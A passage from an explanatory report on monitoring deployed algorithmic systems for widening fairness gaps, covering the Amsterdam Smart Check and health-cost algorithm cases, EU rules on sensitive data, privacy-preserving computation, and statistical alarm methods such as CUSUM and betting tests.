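| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No clear effect |
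| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and so wider than without updates |

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. It had started slightly more accurate for Black patients, so presumably that advantage disappeared before a gap opened in favor of white patients. Updating the model for the whole population would not reliably correct this, because the procedure did not separate the groups.

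The last row of the table shows that a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Without updates, the pneumonia model's gap between men and women shrank because its calibration worsened for men and stayed the same for women. Updating helped men more than women, so the gap returned. Someone who monitored only the gap would have preferred the version with worse predictions for men. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy but reduced its sensitivity to below the original level, so it missed more of the patients who later returned to hospital.

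Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested for many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1% to compensate. They present the later gaps as charts and trend tests, which show the direction of the changes more reliably than their size. Still, the results are strong evidence that a gap can grow without any change to the model, and that routine maintenance may not close it.

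### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put unusual effort into testing a system called Smart Check for bias before release, and a different bias appeared when the city began using it. Smart Check scored welfare applications to identify those that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag can cause harm even if the applicant eventually receives the money. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age.

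The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it calculated the share of all the people in each group who were wrongly flagged, a measure called the false positive share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
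| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. As in the COMPAS dispute, the choice of measure affected which group appeared worse off.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

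To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link in the data between investigation and any characteristic more common among non-Western applicants. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

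The live pilot ran from April to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city, however, reports fewer false positives than under the old method and considers the bias analysis inconclusive.

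"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description because the numbers are small. Suppose for illustration that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a share close to the first model's. A 22% higher rate for women would then mean 146 women and 120 men were wrongly flagged. That gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 6.9, so it could be due to chance. The city would have needed about 4,100 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. More generally, Ferrara points out that every sample size has a smallest disparity it can reliably detect, and that apparent violations in small groups are often noise.

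A small sample is also poor evidence that a system is fair, because the same interval is consistent with a gap twice as large as the one observed. The pilot therefore shows that the earlier correction could not guarantee equal treatment, but it is weak evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women or Dutch applicants.

The cause is uncertain too. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A low threshold would explain the extra false alarms, but not readily why they fell on different groups than before. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the reweighting may have worked better on the earlier applications than on the new ones.

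In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure it would prevent discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. That might have settled the statistical question, but it would have exposed more applicants to possible discrimination. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's analysis had found to be biased.

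### Whether better testing could have caught these gaps

More thorough testing before release would catch some of the gaps that monitoring reveals, but not those that develop later. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 combinations of model and dataset, each monitored for a gap above 0.1 after a fairness correction. Nine exceeded the limit almost immediately, because the correction had never brought them below it. Five exceeded it only after a simulated change in the data, and seven never set off an alarm. A test at release would have caught nine of the 14 problems. However, the researchers chose the size of the simulated changes, so the proportion is weak evidence about real systems.

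Testing can deal with most of the risk from thresholds and updates. A developer can calculate the gap at every plausible threshold in advance and put each new version through the same tests as the original. But after release, someone still has to consult those results when the threshold moves and test each new version. Comparing versions is also difficult. In simulated audits by Ceross and Zhu (2026), reported in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, the true size of a change often fell outside the margin of error, even when the audit correctly showed an increase.

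Developers can partly foresee changes in the people a model assesses. Vanderbilt could have tested its model on the broader population before extending it, and a developer can calculate what would happen if one group's outcome rate rose. Changes in the link between inputs and outcomes are harder to foresee. Tests on older data can show how sensitive a model is to such changes, but in Cook County the direction of the error depended on later changes in house prices.

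It is difficult to test how staff will behave without real staff and real cases. A pilot can provide both, but it may end before staff have learned to trust the system or to ignore it. Feedback loops take even longer to appear, because they depend on data that the system's own decisions have yet to produce. A developer can simulate a loop or plan random checks to counter it, but can only tell from later data whether the plan worked.

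Amsterdam's experience is a difficult case for the objection. The city tested its model on recent applications, corrected it and tested it again, but learned how it would perform on the applicants of 2023 only when it ran the pilot. The Veterans Affairs study more clearly separates problems present at the time of testing from those that develop later. A test in 2013 found that two of the models missed a larger share of women with complications, but it could not have measured how much faster the pneumonia model's accuracy would fall for Black patients over the next ten years.

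## Finding out who is affected: data on groups and outcomes

To detect a fairness gap in a deployed system, a monitor needs more than the system's record of its own decisions. Comparing selection rates requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Comparing error rates also requires knowing the true outcome, such as whether a rejected applicant could have done the job. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because records from Broward County included both the defendants' race and their later arrests. Employers and lenders often have neither kind of data.

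### Asking people and estimating from proxies

Checking a system for ethnic discrimination requires data on ethnicity, even if the system does not use it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a government body that picks students for fraud checks by their type of education, their age and how far they live from their parents. Any of these factors could be closely correlated with ethnicity, and the body can find out only by comparing them with the students' ethnicity.

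The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask. CSIRO's guidance on diversity and inclusion recommends collecting demographic data from users, including age and gender identity, to monitor for bias. The answers are usually reliable, but some people will not give them, and that can distort the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Only 30% of the rejected applicants in group B state their group, compared with 60% of all other applicants. The data then show 120 selected and 240 rejected members of group B, a selection rate of 33%, and the gap appears to be 17 points. If members of group B were less willing to answer regardless of their result, the sample would be smaller but their selection rate would still appear to be about 20%.

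When nobody has asked, a monitor can estimate a person's group from other data, such as surname and address. This is proxy inference. Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. The applicant's address is four times as likely for a member of group B as for a member of group A. Bayes' rule combines the two clues:

$$P(B \mid \text{surname, address}) = \frac{0.3 \times 4}{0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 1} = \frac{1.2}{1.9} \approx 63\%$$

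The calculation assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each group, which is false if relatives settle near one another. It also assumes that applicants resemble the population described by the 30% figure. If members of group B with this surname are half as likely to apply as others with the surname, the estimate falls to 46%, and the applicant now seems more likely to belong to group A. Van Bekkum sees the same problem in the student example, because published figures on ethnicity by postcode cover all residents, not only the students who receive grants.

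A monitor who assigns each person to their more likely group will misclassify some people, and the effect on the measured gap depends on which people are misclassified. The table uses the same 2,000 applicants as before.

| Errors in the proxy | Selection rate, labelled A | Selection rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| A random 20% of each group mislabelled | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
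| Half of group B mislabelled as A, and the tool selects 35% of them but 5% of the rest | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| Half of group B mislabelled as A, and the tool selects 5% of them but 35% of the rest | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

Random errors in assigning people to groups shrink the measured gap because they mix the groups together. Errors connected with the outcome can inflate the gap or hide it completely. This could easily happen with a proxy based on addresses, because it best identifies members of group B who live where the group is concentrated, and a tool may treat those neighbourhoods differently.

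If an applicant's surname and address suggest a 63% chance of belonging to group B and a 37% chance of belonging to group A, the monitor can count the applicant as 0.63 of a person in group B and 0.37 of one in group A instead of choosing one group. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but it treats everyone with the same surname and address alike, so it will understate the gap if the tool rejects members of group B more often than their group A neighbours with the same surname. Surnames and addresses also reveal little about disability or sexual orientation, so some characteristics may have no usable proxy.

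### What EU law allows after release

Collecting or estimating data on which groups people belong to can be illegal in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing several kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum notes that the ban covers four of the six characteristics in the EU's anti-discrimination directives: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. It does not cover age or gender, so companies can monitor both under the ordinary data protection rules. The ban generally also covers ethnicity that a company infers from proxies.

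One exception is the person's explicit consent, which must be freely given. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse, so a hiring company generally cannot treat their consent as freely given. People can also withdraw consent, and anyone who never gives it is missing from the data. Other possible exceptions depend on a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided one for correcting bias in AI.

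Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it covered only the data sets for training, validating and testing a system. On van Bekkum's reading, providers could not use it to look for bias that arose from applying the system in a new setting, and deployers could not use it at all. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but it gave them no clear right to the sensitive data this may require.

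In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their existing permission, which is still tied to the rules on development data. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems, gain a separate permission. The new permission lets them process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not mention training or testing data.

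As worded, the wider permission could let an employer use ethnicity data to check the results of a screening tool already in use. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), suggests that companies may now have a clearer route to testing for discriminatory outcomes in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. But the legislators write in the regulation's preamble that the wider permission should carry the same limitations as the old one, which could include the restriction to development data. He and his colleagues read the Commission's proposal that way before it became law.

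In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the proposed extension in principle but wanted it confined to sufficiently serious biases. They defined this limit by the kind of harm and did not mention the stage of a system's life. They also objected that the Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and the legislators restored the stricter wording.

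The wider reading seems more persuasive, because a preamble can help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. If it is correct, deployers may use sensitive data to check a high-risk system after release, although Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. But providers, who must monitor the system, still have permission only for development data.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must also meet strict conditions, and several of them hamper monitoring:

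- The organisation must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Van Bekkum points out that making representative synthetic data may itself require a sample of real sensitive data.
- It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties or give them access, which makes an outside audit difficult.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. To follow a gap over several years, it would probably have to keep totals for each group instead of individual records.

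Separate amendments to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and still has to negotiate with the Parliament. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the guidelines will cover bias detection. They could settle how far Article 4a reaches.

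### Calculating a gap without seeing anyone's group

Anonymising records protects people from misuse of their data, but it can hide disparities. If an employer deletes names and ethnicity from applications, recruiters cannot use them to discriminate, but nobody can later check whether its hiring tool selects applicants from one ethnic group less often. An alternative is to keep the information in a form that no single organisation can read.

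He and colleagues designed a system of this kind for hiring, working with lawyers and the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. It uses multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses the technique to measure pay gaps by gender and race without seeing any participant's private data.

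In the hiring design, the tool's provider sets up the monitoring. The hiring company, as deployer, holds the applications, scores and decisions. An independent third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit, collects information about which groups candidates belong to.

1. After learning the result of their application, a candidate visits a page run by the third party. A code that does not contain the candidate's name lets the two organisations match their records.
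2. The candidate states their group or declines. The third party turns the answer into a number, using −1 for people who decline.
3. The third party splits the number into two shares. If the group is number 2, it might draw the random number 57, send 59 to the company, keep −57 and delete the original. It also creates shares for people who declined, so that the company cannot tell who answered.
4. The two organisations run a joint calculation on their shares. It checks which candidates belong to each group and leaves out those who declined, without revealing either fact.
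5. The company receives only group-level results, with margins of error, on a dashboard.

A small example shows how the two organisations can count people they cannot identify. Suppose the joint calculation has marked three candidates 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means membership of group B, and has split these marks into shares. The company holds 8, −3 and 5, and the third party holds −7, 3 and −4. The company's shares add up to 10 and the third party's to −8, so there are two members of group B, but neither organisation knows which two. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that a single share gives no clue to the answer.)

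The same method gives the selection rate for a group *g*:

$$\text{selection rate}(g) = \frac{\sum_i Y_i \, I(G_i = g)}{\sum_i I(G_i = g)}$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the company selected candidate *i* and 0 if it did not, and *I* is 1 if the candidate belongs to group *g* and 0 otherwise. The company knows every *Y*, but each *I* stays hidden during the calculation. The design also includes measures of the make-up of the applicant pool, how much attention each group gets from its position in the ranking, and how often qualified candidates succeed.

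InfoJobs tried the system on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 candidates made between January and June 2024. The process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. Most of the work went into combining data sources, preparing the measures and improving the dashboard. In a separate test on synthetic data, the results differed from those of an ordinary calculation by about one part in a billion.

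However, the trial left out the hardest parts. InfoJobs simulated the third party within the company and used only age and gender, which candidates could already give when using the platform. The trial therefore showed that the calculation is practical at scale, but not that applicants will trust an outside organisation with their ethnicity or that regulators will accept their consent as freely given. He et al. say it still has to be decided who may act as the third party and how often to monitor.

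Asking people after the decision should reduce the pressure to consent, but rejected applicants may then be less willing to answer than successful ones. The same pattern shrank the gap from 30 points to 17 in the earlier example. He and colleagues suggest several statistical corrections, including a range of results that allows for every possible answer from the people who declined. They acknowledge that this range may be too wide to act on.

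Small samples are another obstacle. The trial covered 8,429 job offers, with an average of 211 applications each. A group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have about 21 people per offer, and only seven if a third of them answered. Combining offers gives a larger sample but can hide gaps that run in opposite directions at different employers.

The privacy protection depends on the company and the third party remaining independent, because they could recover every answer by pooling their shares. Even without collusion, the results can reveal a candidate's group. If the number of group B members on a dashboard rises from four to five when one new candidate is added, that candidate must belong to group B. Updating the figures in larger batches would reduce this risk.

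### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even with complete group data, an employer would not know whether it had rejected suitable people. The system's own decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the invented screening tool from the first section advances 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and an employer hires them all. The employer will find that 80% of those hired in each group are suitable, and the tool will look fair. The tool rejected suitable people more often in group B, but the employer cannot discover this from its hires because it never sees the rejected people work.

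The employer also cannot estimate the false negative rates from its own records. Anywhere from 0 to 80 of the 80 rejected members of group B could have been suitable, so the group's false negative rate could be anything from 0% to 83%. For group A, the range is 0% to 56%. The gap between the groups could therefore be zero or very large.

The employer could learn more by hiring some rejected applicants at random. But a tenth of the rejected applicants would be only five people from group A and eight from group B, with perhaps one or two suitable people in each set. A large employer could collect enough cases over time, but it would have to hire many people its tool rated unsuitable. In medicine or criminal justice, overriding decisions at random could be dangerous.

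Expert reviewers could instead judge which applicants were qualified. InfoJobs found this unworkable because there were so many job offers. He et al. describe using algorithmic matching scores as a substitute, but if those scores share the screening tool's biases, the comparison will miss the errors those biases cause. The researchers propose that people and software do the labelling together, but they have not tested this.

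Some outcomes appear too late to be of much use. ProPublica had to follow defendants for two years to see who reoffended. If a lender also waits two years to count defaults but updates its model every six months, it will have made four updates by the time it has the results for one version. Selection rates are available immediately, so the lender can monitor them in the meantime, but they cannot show whether it is turning down people who would have repaid.

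### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

An organisation may also have plenty of outcome data that measure the wrong thing. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted patients' healthcare costs, although the programme was meant to help people with the greatest medical need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). They had the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital, including scores, costs and diagnoses. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a monitor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found no racial bias.

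The diagnoses showed that, at the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for equally ill white patients. The algorithm had correctly learned this spending pattern, so it underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change in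 a separate experiment and found a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a new model was trained to predict total cost and 26.7% when one was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

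## Detecting a widening gap and correcting it

An organisation that has data on groups and outcomes must still tell a real change in the fairness gap from ordinary weekly variation. It can do this with a monitoring loop that logs the system's decisions, computes the gap for each period and compares it with a baseline. When the gap has widened too far, an alarm alerts staff, who look for the cause, correct it and measure again.

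A hypothetical employer screens 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B each week. At release, its tool selects 30% of group A and 27% of group B, a gap of 3 percentage points. At the start of week 13, the provider installs an update, and group B's selection rate falls to 21% while group A's stays the same. The gap is now 9 points, and the tool selects about six fewer people from group B each week. The employer sees only the weekly counts, which vary by chance.

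### Logging decisions and choosing a baseline

For each applicant, the employer should log the date, the model version, the score, the threshold in force, the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's final decision. Logging the version and threshold helps staff trace a change later. The final decision matters because recruiters may override the tool more often for one group than for another.

Overall figures would not reveal the problem, because the tool now selects 28.2% of all applicants, down from 29.4%, and that drop is well within normal weekly variation. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated fraud detector. A change in the data reduced wrongly declined payments in some customer segments and increased them in others. The total number did not rise, so the total cost of errors barely changed.

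The baseline should stay fixed, because a gap that widened by one point a month would never look alarming if the employer compared each month only with the month before. But comparison with a fixed baseline would never flag the 3-point gap that existed at release, so the employer also needs an absolute limit. Under the four-fifths rule, group B's rate must be at least 24% when group A's is 30%. The tool passed at release, when group B's rate was 90% of group A's, but fails after the update, when it is 70%.

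### Why one week is too short

The standard error shows how far a measured gap typically strays from the true one by chance. For one week after the update it is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{100}} \approx 0.047$$

A measured gap of 9 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 18.2 points, which includes both zero and the 3-point baseline. A test on a single week's data would detect a significant rise above the baseline only about one time in four.

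Pooling four weeks of data halves the standard error to 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 4.4 to 13.6 points and excludes the baseline. Group B accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty because it is smaller. Doubling the number of applicants from group B would cut the one-week standard error from 4.7 to 3.7 points, while doubling group A would cut it only to 4.4.

These calculations assume the baseline is exact. If the employer had estimated it from only four weeks of data, the baseline would have its own standard error of 2.5 points, and the rise from 3 to 9 would no longer be significant. Half a year of baseline data would remove most of this problem.

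### Adding up small excesses

Pooling fixed blocks of four weeks is slow if the change comes in the middle of a block. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead adds up each week's excess:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - \text{baseline} - \text{allowance})$$

The allowance is a margin that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends setting it to half the change that the monitor should detect. The employer wants to detect a rise of 6 points, so it sets the allowance at 0.03. The baseline is also 0.03, so each week the employer adds the measured gap to the running total, *S*, and subtracts 0.06. If the total would fall below zero, the employer sets it to zero. The alarm sounds when *S* passes 0.10.

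The table gives one possible course of events around the update.

| Week | Selected from A (of 400) | Selected from B (of 100) | Gap, points | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 118 | 22 | 7.5 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 122 | 29 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 13 (update) | 122 | 24 | 6.5 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 120 | 19 | 11.0 | 0.055 |
| 15 | 122 | 25 | 5.5 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 118 | 18 | 11.5 | 0.105 |

None of these weeks would show a significant rise on its own. Week 11 looks worse than week 13, even though the tool had not yet changed in week 11. The alarm goes off in week 16 because the excesses have added up.

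The usual measure of such a rule is its average run length, which JMP's statistical software guide, *CUSUM Control Charts*, defines as the average number of samples before a signal. With these settings, a standard approximation gives about four weeks between the change and the alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about once every 55 weeks. A rule that judged each week separately and gave as few false alarms would take about six weeks to detect the change. The CUSUM's advantage is larger for smaller changes. If group B's rate fell only to 24%, the CUSUM would take about 10 weeks and the single-week rule about 16.

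A single result may reveal a large jump in the gap. In a comparison published by JMP, a chart that judges each sample alone detected a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster than a CUSUM did. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM was faster, taking about 10 samples on average against 44 for the single-sample chart.

### Setting the alarm level

Raising the employer's alarm level to 0.15 would cut false alarms to about one every four years, but detection would take five or six weeks. In the simulated fraud detector, a stricter trigger increased the average delay from 18 to 35 batches of 1,000 transactions, and an even stricter one missed a fifth of the changes.

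*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated medical data. It measured the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those with public insurance or none. The 48 runs covered 16 diseases in each of three simulated patient populations, and each measurement used 1,200 patients. The paper set the alarm level as a multiple of the normal variation in the gap.

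| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 10 periods |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 21 periods |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 52 periods |

No alarm level detected every change. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The populations differed in how much the gap varied before any change, so an alarm level that suited one failed in another.

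The employer could run into this problem without changing its tool. If applications from group B halved to 50 a week, the gap would vary more and the same settings would give a false alarm every four or five months. The employer would have to recalculate the alarm level. A vendor's default setting has the same weakness, because the vendor cannot know how much the gap normally varies at each customer.

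### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

Ordinary significance tests are designed for data that is collected to a size chosen in advance and analyzed once. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week on fresh data, has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm within a year. An auditor who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually report discrimination in a fair system.

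Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that avoids this. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the tool favours group A. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, let *Y* be 1 if the tool selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. The sceptic's wealth *K* changes as follows, where λ is the share staked:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} \times \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_{A,t} - Y_{B,t})\right)$$

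With a stake of 0.25, wealth rises by 25% when the tool selects only the applicant from group A, falls by 25% when it selects only the one from group B, and stays the same when it treats both alike. If the two selection rates are equal, the sceptic cannot expect to gain, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore check the results after every applicant and stop at any time, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

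The employer would want to tolerate the 3-point baseline, which it can do by subtracting 0.03 inside the inner brackets. The expected waiting time then depends on Δ, the true gap, and ε, the tolerated one. Apart from a constant factor, it is at most:

$$\frac{1}{(\Delta - \varepsilon)^2} \log \frac{1}{\alpha(\Delta - \varepsilon)^2}$$

Here α is the permitted false-alarm risk. Halving the excess more than quadruples this limit, so proving a small gap takes a lot of data.

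In the employer's case, a sceptic could compare each applicant from group B with the average of four from group A. If the sceptic started betting on the day of the update with the ideal stake, they would reach $20 in about four weeks. But nobody knows the date or the ideal stake in advance, and a sceptic who had bet that heavily during a year without change would have lost almost everything before the update. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it according to the results so far.

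They compared their betting test with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating a conventional test on each new batch sometimes gave false alarms more than half the time. Tightening the significance level with each batch controlled this but slowed detection, and the false alarm rate still exceeded 10% in some runs after the data changed. The betting test kept false alarms within its limit. In simulations reported in *What Changed?* (2026), a related test gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

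An employer that monitors its own tool can probably accept one false alarm a year, and the CUSUM is simpler to run. An outside auditor who intends to accuse a company of discrimination has more reason to use a test whose error rate holds no matter how often they check the data.

### Many subgroups

Monitoring more groups makes false alarms more likely. Six ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combinations. If each had its own CUSUM with one false alarm a year, staff would investigate a false alarm about every ten days, and they might stop taking alarms seriously.

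The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. In the betting test, wealth for at least one group would have to reach $720 instead of $20, which takes roughly twice as long. The correction wastes evidence if the tool has become worse for many groups at once, because the test uses only the strongest evidence from any one group.

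*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to combine evidence across groups. Multiplying the groups' wealth together works quickly when most groups are affected. When only a few are, the unaffected groups drag the product down, and averaging is more reliable. The paper's balanced test puts half the starting wealth on each method and is nearly as fast as the faster one, even if no one knows in advance how many groups are affected.

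In a simulation with 250 data streams, the product and the balanced test both raised an alarm within about 50 steps when 75% of the streams had a problem. When only a few streams were affected, the product failed to raise an alarm within 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was nearly as fast as Bonferroni. In fairness monitoring, an alarm shows that at least one group has a problem but doesn't identify which. Multiplying the evidence is safe only if the streams are independent, but overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, include some of the same people.

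No way of combining groups can make up for a lack of data. If a subgroup has five applicants a week, the estimate for it has a standard error of about 20 percentage points after one week and 10 after four. Ferrara proposes a conventional test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. Roy and colleagues advise auditors to show the smallest gap they could have detected beside each result, because otherwise a group too small to test looks the same on a dashboard as one the tool treats fairly.

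### When the owner keeps updating the model

An outside audit can take months, and if the owner replaces the model during that time, the audit's result describes a model that nobody uses. Earlier work by Yan and Zhang dealt with this by requiring the new model to give the same answers on the audited cases, but that left the owner almost no room to change the model.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, require only that the gap in selection rates stay the same. Two models can have the same gap and still select different people, so the model's owner keeps some freedom to change it. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models that may replace it. In what they call weak auditing, the auditor estimates the gap and finds one model in the class that preserves it. In strong auditing, the auditor finds all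 such models, so that the owner can choose among them.

Their main result concerns how many decisions the auditor needs. They define the statistical parity dimension, or SP dimension, which measures how many distinct patterns of treatment of the two groups a class of models can produce. Weak auditing is possible exactly when this number is finite. To estimate the gap to within ε, the auditor needs a sample at least proportional to:

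$$\frac{\text{SP dimension}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data it takes to learn a model from a given class. An auditor can therefore check the gap without reconstructing the model. But the audit needs more data as the permitted replacements become more flexible, and it is impossible for a class with infinite VC dimension.

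The guarantees require a lot of data. For a finite list of *N* possible replacements, a margin ε and a permitted failure risk δ, Ajarra and Basu give a sufficient sample size of about (18/ε²) × log(8*N*/δ). With 1,000 replacements, a margin of 3 percentage points and a 5% risk, this is about 240,000 decisions, or nine years of the employer's applicants. Estimating the gap of one fixed model with the same margin would take about 11 weeks. The larger figure covers the worst case, and real audits may need much less data.

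Ajarra and Basu tried the method on the COMPAS data and on student grades, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 decisions, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the student data. Both errors are larger than the half-point tolerance that Ajarra and Basu say the estimates meet.

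The theory also assumes that the owner describes its future models truthfully and that the population being assessed stays the same. A new model that preserves the gap among last year's applicants may not preserve it among this year's. The method can narrow down which updates need a closer look, but someone still has to monitor the model the owner chooses.

### What existing tools compute

Software can automate the early steps of the loop. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that the open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn calculate fairness measures for one dataset at one point in time. An organisation must therefore schedule the calculations and compare the results itself.

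Commercial products do more of this work. According to AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates a bias measure and its confidence interval for a window of live data, and raises an alert if the whole interval lies outside a range the customer allows. This prevents many false alarms, but Clarify tests each window separately. If the employer used weekly windows, a 95% interval and an upper limit of 6 points, the true gap of 9 points would trigger an alert in only about one week in eight.

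IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists measures that compare how often monitored and reference groups receive a favourable outcome. Customers of IBM's watsonx.governance can set a minimum sample size, baseline data and alert thresholds, as IBM explains in its instructions for configuring fairness evaluations. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the customer chooses the protected features, fairness measure, favourable outcome and threshold. Each protected feature must be a column in the customer's data, so an employer without group data cannot use this monitoring.

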